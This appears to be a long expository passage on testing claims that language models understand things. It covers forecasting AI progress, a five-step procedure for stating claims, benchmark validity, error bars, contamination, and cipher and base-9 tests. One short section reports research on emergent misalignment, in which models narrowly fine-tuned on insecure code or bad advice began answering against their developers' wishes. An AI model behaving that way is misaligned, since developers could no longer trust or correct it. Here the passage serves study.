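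The next large test came later in 2022, with 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated progress on MMLU and two other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

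A more recent example concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that when the benchmark was introduced, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to forecast the best score on these hard problems in the coming years. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

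The experts were clearly wrong about the question they were asked, because the institute counts this score as a minimum for the final result. It is less clear how badly they misjudged the models. According to a comment under the institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The median forecast of 14% equals about two problems. A difference of three problems could partly be luck, and the institute notes that scores may be lower on later sets.

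Other forecasters have done better. In a survey about progress during 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks of programming, computer use, cybersecurity and mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with what happened:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
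| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and one of the other three was too high. The forecasters had signed up through an AI newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. This made them less likely than most to underestimate progress, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well experts in general predict it.

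The forecasters' worst miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons some of them gave and found that many had based their forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. In this case, extending the trend would have predicted the result better than judging which tasks are difficult for a model.

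### Guessing from a single answer

Most people who use a chatbot never look at benchmarks and instead judge what else it can do after seeing it answer a few questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using participants recruited online who were not AI experts. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples.

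People's guesses followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict, but those patterns didn't always match how the models behaved. In one example, participants saw a correct answer to a puzzle about football players swapping positions and became more confident that the model would solve another one. Llama-2-70B solved the first puzzle but failed the second, which was worded very similarly. It also answered a question about an economic quantity correctly and then got a simple sum wrong. A person who can answer the economics question can almost always do the sum, but this doesn't hold for language models.

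Better models could make overconfidence more harmful. Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched what each of eight language models got right. When mistakes and missed opportunities counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57 out of 1. When mistakes counted so heavily that a sensible user would want to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, below the 0.392 of the much weaker Alpaca. The difference is small, and the expectations came from a statistical model of the participants' guesses. The language models are also old by now, and people have had more time to learn where such systems fail. The study still shows that someone's impression of a model can be reasonable by human standards and yet lead them to trust it with the wrong questions.

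### A result that experts didn't expect

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model also began to go against what its developers wanted when it answered open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Such a model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, unlike a model that someone has tricked into ignoring its safety training.

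Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect with bad medical advice and other narrow training data, and pointed out that experts surveyed before publication had not anticipated it. That is good evidence of a gap in what experts knew about fine-tuning, but we can't infer from it how often they are wrong, since people remember this result partly because it was surprising. A fair estimate would need forecasts for many experiments, including ones that turned out as everyone expected.

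Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that the effect is partly predictable. They recorded a model's activations for each test question before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict differences in how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. So measurements taken in advance can help predict a result that experts missed, but only once somebody knows to look for that result.

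### What intuition is good for

Researchers can't test everything, so they need judgement to decide which tasks to try, which explanations to take seriously and which measurements would distinguish between those explanations. Even a wrong hunch can be worth following if the test could show that it is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues gave reasons for assuming that the loss would follow a three-term formula, but they needed hundreds of training runs to find the constants and another large run to check the resulting advice.

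Intuition can't replace experimental results. Experts who were confident about the wrong research idea would have discovered their mistake by running the experiment, and users who gave Llama-2 the second football puzzle would have seen that it couldn't solve it. Testing only for the failures experts expect can also miss others. Betley and colleagues would have missed emergent misalignment if they had tested their model only on code.

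### Can you predict a model without understanding it?

Some of the best predictors described above don't explain their predictions, so a researcher could use them to make good predictions without learning why they were right. The predictor in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* is a neural network whose weights nobody has labelled. Wen and colleagues' system got 77% when they trained it on outcomes alone, but its accuracy fell to 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first.

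Understanding seems to involve more than reliably predicting what will happen. People made useful tide tables from past records long before anyone could explain the tides. They understood the pattern without knowing about gravity, but they didn't understand why the sea rises.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is similar, but it does more than extrapolate from past measurements. It predicts the effect of using fewer weights and more text, which they tested by training Chinchilla that way. This shows real understanding of how the loss depends on size and data, but the formula doesn't predict how Chinchilla answers a chemistry question. It also doesn't explain its own constants. Theory for simpler networks suggests exponents of about one half, while the fitted ones are closer to one third. Because theory doesn't supply the right values, a developer who changes the training data or method has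 to measure them again.

Knowing a mechanism can justify predictions about cases unlike any seen before. Prakash and colleagues used their account of how a model tracks beliefs to predict that it would answer "beer" in an experiment where ordinary copying would have produced "tea", and it did answer "beer". Anyone who claims to know how a model works should be able to make predictions like this, and a good forecasting record alone doesn't show that they can.

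## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

"The model understands contracts" doesn't yet predict anything. Before anyone can check it, they need to know which model it is about, what understanding a contract involves and what a model without that understanding would do differently. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose a procedure for supplying these details. They treat every such claim as having the form "S understands T" and work through it in five steps:

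1. Name the system, S.
2. Name the target, T.
3. Say which notion of understanding the claim uses.
4. Check that the evidence fits that notion and covers everything the claim covers. If it doesn't, narrow the claim.
5. Say whether S understands T.

After the fourth step, people often have to return to the first two, because evidence about one version of a model and one kind of contract rarely supports a claim about every version and every kind of contract.

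### The system and the target

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can name a system. A base system is a type of technology, such as language models in general. A trained system is one result of training, with fixed weights, such as GPT-4. An embedded system is a trained system that can draw on something else while it works, such as a search engine or a person who prompts it step by step. A distributed system is the whole arrangement, such as the model and that person as a unit.

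Embedded and distributed systems can have the same parts, but claims about them attribute understanding to different things. A logic graduate with pencil and paper may understand a proof that she couldn't follow in her head, and we say that she understands it. People who ask whether science understands consciousness needn't be asking about any single scientist. The reply to Searle that the whole room understands Chinese likewise attributes understanding to the distributed system rather than to one part of it.

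The level of system that a claim describes determines which results are relevant. If a model answers a legal question correctly after searching the web, the result supports a claim about the model with web access, but the model alone might have failed. "No language model can understand language" is a claim about base systems, and one clear success would refute it, though failures by particular models can't prove it. Some commercial products pass a question to one of several models without showing which, so a tester may have to name the product and the date instead of the model.

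"Language" is too broad a target because it includes word meanings, English grammar and much else, and a system could understand one of these without the others.

### What counts as understanding

On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to do things such as predict how it will behave or say what would happen if part of it were different. On a model-based account, it means having a suitable internal model of the thing, such as a representation of how its parts depend on one another. Some accounts require both. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) requires an internal model that captures real regularities in its target and that the system uses to make adequate predictions. On that account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its training data has none.

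Either account can add two requirements. One concerns causal history. The system must have acquired its ability or internal model through the right kind of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in the same state. Anyone who thinks the system understands only the first Alex must be relying on its history, because its abilities and internal states would be the same either way. The dispute over whether a model's words refer to anything is largely about this requirement.

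The other optional requirement is subjective experience. Someone might hold that a chatbot can't understand anxiety unless it has felt anxious. Researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience, so a claim that includes this requirement can't be fully tested at present. It is better to find this out at step three, before testing begins.

### The look-up table and the equation

The fourth step depends on whether a result *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* of it. Crossing the finish line first constitutes winning a race, whereas a high temperature is only evidence of infection. People who report test scores often don't say which kind of result they take a score to be.

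Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a three-second fall, it gives about 44 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the falls recorded in the table. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

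Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because he considers the score at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because she treats the score as indirect evidence and only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. They agree on every fact about the programs, so repeating or lengthening the test wouldn't reduce their disagreement.

A different test might distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. Someone with an ability-based account can therefore also prefer EQUATION, provided the ability includes handling new cases. Most researchers who use benchmarks seem to think this way. They usually treat a score on a hundred questions as evidence of a wider ability that extends to thousands of questions not on the test.

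To test a claim of understanding on an ability-based account, we have to decide how far the ability extends. EQUATION's success in a vacuum might show that it understands falling objects, or only falling objects in a vacuum. On a model-based account, the difficulty is that a system might have the right internal structure but not use it. We would hesitate to say that a student understands the law of gravity if she constantly misapplied it, even if a scan showed that her brain encoded the law.

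### Three tiers of internal structure

Anyone who chooses a model-based account must also say which internal properties matter. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They describe three tiers of understanding, each of which requires a different finding to establish.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the many ways one thing can appear. To show that a model has it, researchers need a feature (a direction in the model's activations) that responds to the thing however someone describes it, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects the model's output. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, that responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages. When they held the feature at ten times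 its usual maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. To test for it when the facts change, researchers need to find an internal record that tracks the changes and that the model uses. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One move can flip many discs, so it is hard to work out the board's state from the list. But probes could read the state from the model's activations, and when researchers edited a disc in this record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the edited board.

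Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. To show that a model has it, researchers need to find a circuit that works out answers instead of recalling them. A circuit is a subset of the model's components proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. One small model learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13. At first it answered almost all its training examples correctly but few other sums. Later it solved nearly all the sums it had never seen, and researchers traced this to a circuit that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

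A finding on one tier doesn't support a claim about a higher one, since a model could have a feature for the bridge without any record of where the bridge is. Finding a mechanism also doesn't show that it is the main cause of the model's answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, good and bad, that run in parallel. In one case, researchers identified a circuit that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to the content. A claim about principled understanding should therefore name the task, and the evidence should show that the circuit largely determines the model's answers on that task.

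### "The model understands contracts"

Suppose someone says a chatbot understands contracts after it has explained their lease well. To make the claim testable, they might specify the system as Claude Opus 4.6 without web access or other tools. "Contracts" is too broad, since it could include drafting them, spotting illegal terms or predicting what a judge will do. They could narrow it to how the clauses of a commercial contract in English affect one another. If they want help checking contracts, a definition of understanding based on ability fits best: the model should be able to say what the parties owe each other and how that would change if a clause were different. The model's history and whether it has experiences don't matter for this purpose.

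Arbel and Hoffman (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took three real contracts, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would decide. In one dispute, a tea company told its supplier to expect an order for about 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes. Members of the public were right 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Six language models averaged 88%, and Opus 4.6 got 100%.

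That result alone doesn't show that Opus 4.6 understands contracts. Arbel and Hoffman also ran the test giving the models only the contract's title and the dispute, and average accuracy fell only to 68%. It didn't fall at all for two of the three contracts, apparently because the models could do as well from knowing what such contracts usually say. Accuracy dropped almost to chance only for the third, an artist's contract with unusual terms.

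In another version, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side but kept the questions and options the same. Accuracy fell to 60%, apparently measured against the original answers. They reasonably take the fall as a sign that the models responded to the new text, but a reader who relied only on the text would presumably have chosen the original answers less often. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the contract itself.

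Results from a follow-up question about the bottles support the same conclusion. In 84 runs, a model correctly said that the tea company had to pay, but it then chose the wrong price in every one, including 81 where it chose the ordinary contract price. Perhaps the rest of the contract gave too few clues about the price, though people did much better on this question.

At step four, the speaker can settle for a narrower claim, that recent models often predict a missing term correctly, largely from knowledge of what is usual. Or they can look for evidence that tests the original claim. A suitable test might use 200 contracts written after the model's training ended. For each, lawyers would write a yes-or-no question about a dispute and two altered versions of the contract, one with a change that reverses the right answer and one with a change that doesn't affect it. The model would get credit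 only for answering correctly on all three versions. A model that ignored the text and relied on what is usual would give the same answer each time and score zero, and random guessing would score 12.5%.

The test includes a harmless change to catch a model that reacts to everything. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted ambiguities, omissions and contradictions in over 7,500 contracts. In one of their two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected about 92% of the flaws, but its overall accuracy was about 48%. Calculating from the published figures, it also flagged about 96% of the cases without a planted flaw. All four models in the study are small or old, so the result is little evidence about Opus 4.6, but it shows why a hit rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

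The claim now reads: *Claude Opus 4.6, without tools, can tell how changing one clause of an English-language commercial contract affects what the parties owe each other, about as reliably as experienced contract lawyers.* It would be refuted if the model scored, say, more than ten percentage points below such lawyers on the same 200 sets. The ten-point threshold is a judgement. Someone with more at stake might choose five, but they should choose before seeing the results. On Arbel and Hoffman's evidence, the verdict at step five is "not yet shown", because they used only three contracts for their main experiment and not all the lawyers they recruited were contract specialists.

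Someone with a model-based notion of understanding would need different evidence. They might look for an internal state that represents who bears the cost of unsold stock, stays the same when the wording changes, and alters the model's answers about payment and storage when researchers edit it. Outsiders can't run this test on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. A perfect score on the 200 sets would be a reason to expect that such a state exists, but it wouldn't be enough to establish it.

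### Does the definition settle the answer?

The definition chosen in step three may seem to determine the result before any testing, since the model would count as understanding contracts under an easy definition but not under a hard one.

A definition of understanding can favor a particular design. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) defines a machine's understanding of a statement by five measurable tests: whether the machine can check the statement, connect it to what it already holds, derive consequences from it, act on it and report the limits of its own knowledge. The paper also proposes an architecture and describes understanding as a property that the architecture confers. To pass the test on deriving consequences, a machine must record its inference method and trace each conclusion back to its premises. This requirement suits the proposed design, but a language model that drew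 every conclusion correctly could still fail if it didn't keep such a record.

Most definitions determine only which facts matter, and somebody still has to find out what those facts are. If understanding falling objects means making correct predictions for new times, one has to run both programs to learn which of them does it. A speaker can check a definition by describing, before the test, one result that would make the system pass and another that would make it fail. The speaker can also apply the definition to a person and to a look-up table. If it implies that the table understands physics or that most lawyers don't understand contracts, it probably isn't what the speaker meant.

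More than one definition may pass these checks, and people who choose different ones can still reach opposite verdicts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that disputes over machine understanding often come more from differing definitions than from disagreement about facts, but that clarifying concepts can't by itself determine whether a system understands. Chen and colleagues compare these disputes to the debate about fairness in AI, where conflicting definitions led people to different conclusions. They suggest choosing a definition that suits the system's purpose. Abilities matter most for a tool, internal models matter most for a system that scientists study to learn about chess or the mind, and history and experience may matter more for a therapist or companion.

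Even though the choice of definition depends on its purpose, some definitions are better than others. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) derives a definition from what the concept does for people, who need knowledge that they can store, demonstrate, pass on to others and use to make predictions. It concludes that predictive success alone isn't enough, because a system can predict well from either shallow regularities in its training text or the structure of the subject. This difference matters even to someone who only wants a tool, since a system that relies on shallow regularities is more likely to fail on an unusual contract.

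The objection is right about one common abuse, establishing a narrow claim and then announcing the broad one. McDermott's advice about labels helps prevent this. The claim about Opus 4.6 above doesn't use the word "understands", and a report of the test could leave it out too. Critics who think the report then lacks something essential can say what it is.

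## Judging evidence from tests of behaviour

A test score is evidence about a model's ability only if the test measures that ability and the answers were not in the model's training data. A difference between two scores must also be larger than chance would produce. If a model does well on a test that meets these conditions, testers can change the task slightly and see whether it still succeeds. If it does badly, they have to ask whether it lacks the ability or failed because of something else about the test.

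### Does the test measure the named ability?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is supposed to measure, the task that stands in for that phenomenon, and the metric that turns answers into a score. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the final number exactly matches the correct answer.

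A model can get a GSM8K word problem wrong even if its reasoning is sound. It may misread the story, or choose the right steps and then multiply badly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 17 × 24 and having the scoring program calculate the result. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure "logical reasoning". The construct validity of a score depends on the claim it is used to support.

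Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers, most of them recent, that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they tested, but nearly half of the definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Some benchmark makers reused easily obtained questions. Exams that pupils sit without a calculator, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score on them wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

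The 16.0% figure covers only papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how often later papers or company announcements report uncertainty. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

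*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) starts from a method that psychologists use to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores. If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. When Kearns applied a standard version to 19 tasks, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. That factor partly reflected how many weights each model had, so someone could easily mistake size for general ability.

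Kearns's own version treats model size as an influence on abilities, and scores as imperfect measures of them. It produced two large factors, explaining 41% and 36%. But a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores gave almost the same split, so the rescaling may have made most of the difference. In predicting scores on a task left out of the fitting, Kearns's version had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks. For now, people still have to argue for a test's construct validity from its design and the mistakes models make on it.

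### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose model A answers 85% of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 80%. The 100 questions are a sample of all those the testers could have asked, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to allow for this. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

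SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives standard errors of 3.6 percentage points for A and 4.0 for B. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 5.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15.5 points in A's favour to 5.5 points in B's. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and the interval would run from 2.6 to 7.4 points in A's favour, so the same five-point gap would be good evidence that A is better at questions of this kind.

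If both models answered the same questions, testers can estimate the gap between them more precisely by comparing the results question by question. Suppose both models were right on 78 of the 100 questions and both were wrong on 13, while A alone was right on 7 and B alone on 2. A still has 85 and B has 80, but they got largely the same questions wrong, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would have moved both scores together. Taking this into account reduces the standard error of the gap from 5.4 points to 3.0. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible, since it requires no extra testing.

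Even so, a gap of five points with a standard error of 3.0 isn't convincing. Only nine questions separated the models. If A and B were equally good, each of the nine would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur 18% of the time. The usual approximation puts this probability at only 9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas become unreliable below a few hundred questions, including in paired comparisons. If a model solves none of 15 problems, for example, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if we could be certain that the model would never solve one. A Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 0 to about 20%.

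The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller took this into account, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

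Models also often give different answers to the same question when asked twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this variation across many benchmarks and found that in paired comparisons it usually exceeds the variation due to the choice of questions. Testers can reduce the effect of inconsistent answers on the score by averaging several answers to each question. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, but further repeats can't bring the total cut above two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

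*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the 1.2-point standard error in the 2,000-question example, the correct value would be between 2.0 and 3.0 points, and at the upper end the gap between A and B would no longer be clear.

Ranking many models adds another problem, because comparing enough pairs will produce some large gaps by luck. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have looked significant on its own because it was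 more than two standard errors wide. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and paired comparisons of the models' individual answers might have left fewer gaps unclear.

Those scores date from 2024, but the problem gets worse as models improve, because the best ones all score near the top of a benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had become highly saturated, meaning that they barely separated the leading models.

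### Could the model have seen the answers?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Public benchmarks are copied onto websites and into papers and code repositories, where developers also collect training text, so contamination can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. If a model would get 70% of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%, which would not look suspicious.

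The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long strings of words from the test. Outsiders usually can't do this, and such a search misses paraphrases and translations. Some benchmark makers add a "canary", a unique random string, to their files. A model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. If outsiders can see the probabilities a model assigns to text, they can also compare the published order of the questions with shuffled orders. The published order is usually arbitrary, so a model that consistently gives it a higher probability has probably seen the file. A negative result from any of these methods doesn't rule out contamination.

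Testers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new problems resembling those in GSM8K, and that contamination is the likely reason. This method works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones and there are enough of them. In the example above, the model would score 76% on the old test and about 70% on new questions. With 2,000 old questions and 200 new ones, the standard error of that six-point drop would be 3.4 points, which is too large to be confident that the drop is real. With 1,000 new questions, it would be 1.7 points.

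A program can also generate new questions on demand. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) proposes using Caesar ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A tester can encode any text with any shift. The model will have read about such ciphers in training, but learning a method from examples is different from memorising the answers.

Writing new test questions doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Bean and colleagues point out that if developers keep choosing techniques that raise a benchmark score, their model can end up unusually well suited to that benchmark, even if it has never seen any of the questions.

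### Improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that training language models to predict likely text should affect how they do on other tasks, even those where a simple rule determines the answer. One test used a cipher that is decoded by moving each letter back 13 places, a rule that works equally well for ordinary and strange sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

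GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of common tasks. For example, the cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places appears in internet text over 100 times more often than the one that shifts each letter by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but from the 12-place cipher it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A reader who saw only the second reply would have had no reason to doubt it, since it was a fluent English sentence.

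A year after the GPT-4 tests, the same team repeated some of them on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks. For example, it made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But a difference is hard to detect when scores are this close to perfect. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by starting every word with the same letter, the model was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

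Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models, including recent ones, on a task even simpler than a cipher. They repeated a symbol, with a separator between repetitions, and asked each model to count the symbols. Each model counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

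The choice of separator should make no difference to anyone who is counting. It would therefore be wrong to say that this model "can count to 89" without saying what it was counting. The ranking of models was much more stable. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, the choice of model explained about 77% of the variation in the limit, and the way the sequence was written explained 6%. A test can therefore be useful for comparing very different models even if it is a poor guide to exactly what one of them can do.

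### Unfamiliar rules

McCoy and colleagues mostly changed the text of a task and kept its rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Wu and colleagues instead took tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each, such as the starting positions of chess pieces or the number base in arithmetic. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, so "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so the answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89. GPT-4 got nearly all two-digit sums right in base 10 but far fewer in base 9.

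A model might fail such a test only because it didn't understand the instructions, so Wu and colleagues added simple control questions, such as which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 often answered these correctly and still got the sums wrong. On most of the tasks it did better than chance under the new rules, so it hadn't simply memorised answers. Wu and colleagues concluded that it had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the familiar version.

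A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret here than in the cipher experiment. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. A tester who changes a rule should expect the task to get somewhat harder even for someone who fully understands it. Wu and colleagues' results don't establish precisely how much harder it gets for people working under the same conditions.

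Models have improved since then, but training them to reason hasn't always removed this weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary questions and on questions that introduced a rule contradicting what the models had learned. The model with 7 billion weights answered 74.8% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 41.2% of those with a contradictory rule. For the model with 3 billion weights, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that the models consistently recite what they know instead of applying the new rule. "Consistently" is too strong, because the larger model still answered 41.2% of these questions correctly, and the result doesn't tell us much about far larger models.

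### Explaining a concept and using it

A teacher usually assumes that a student who explains a concept correctly can also recognise examples of it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues asked whether the same assumption holds for language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't fit.

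Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Examiners can choose questions that anyone with one of the usual misconceptions will get wrong. If models have different misconceptions, they could pass the exam without understanding the subject.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they often failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly. When they had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, the failure rate was 55%. This figure is scaled so that pure guessing would score 100%, so a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong. The rate was 40% both when the models had to produce an example and when they had to edit one.

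A correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept. But most of the models' answers were right, so the results don't show that they had no grasp of the concepts. It would also help to know how often people fail in the same way, since many students can define a sonnet but can't write one. All seven models date from before mid-2025, so anyone applying the result to a current model would need to give it both kinds of question.

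### Is a failure a real lack?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A child may fail a false-belief test because the question confuses her, even though she knows that other people can be wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues give the similar example of a language model trained only to predict text, which may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, for example when the people get instructions and practice questions and the model gets neither.

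The way a tester asks a question can greatly change how well a model does. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a follow-up to the cipher experiments, GPT-4 decoded nothing correctly for most shifts when it had to answer directly. Its average accuracy rose to 32% when the prompt showed how to work letter by letter. A tester who ran only the first version might have concluded that GPT-4 couldn't decode these ciphers.

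A single attempt can also hide what a model is able to do. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts will usually fail once, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. For a user who needs a reliable answer, the 10% matters most. For someone who wants to know whether the model could ever do something dangerous, the 88% may matter more. (On a multiple-choice test, repeated attempts prove little, because guessing will eventually find the right answer.)

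A model's defender could also misuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming every failure on the prompt or the format. To avoid this, the defender should name the obstacle that caused the failure and predict that the model will succeed without it. GPT-4's improvement on ciphers partly supports such an explanation, but the model still got about two-thirds of them wrong.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

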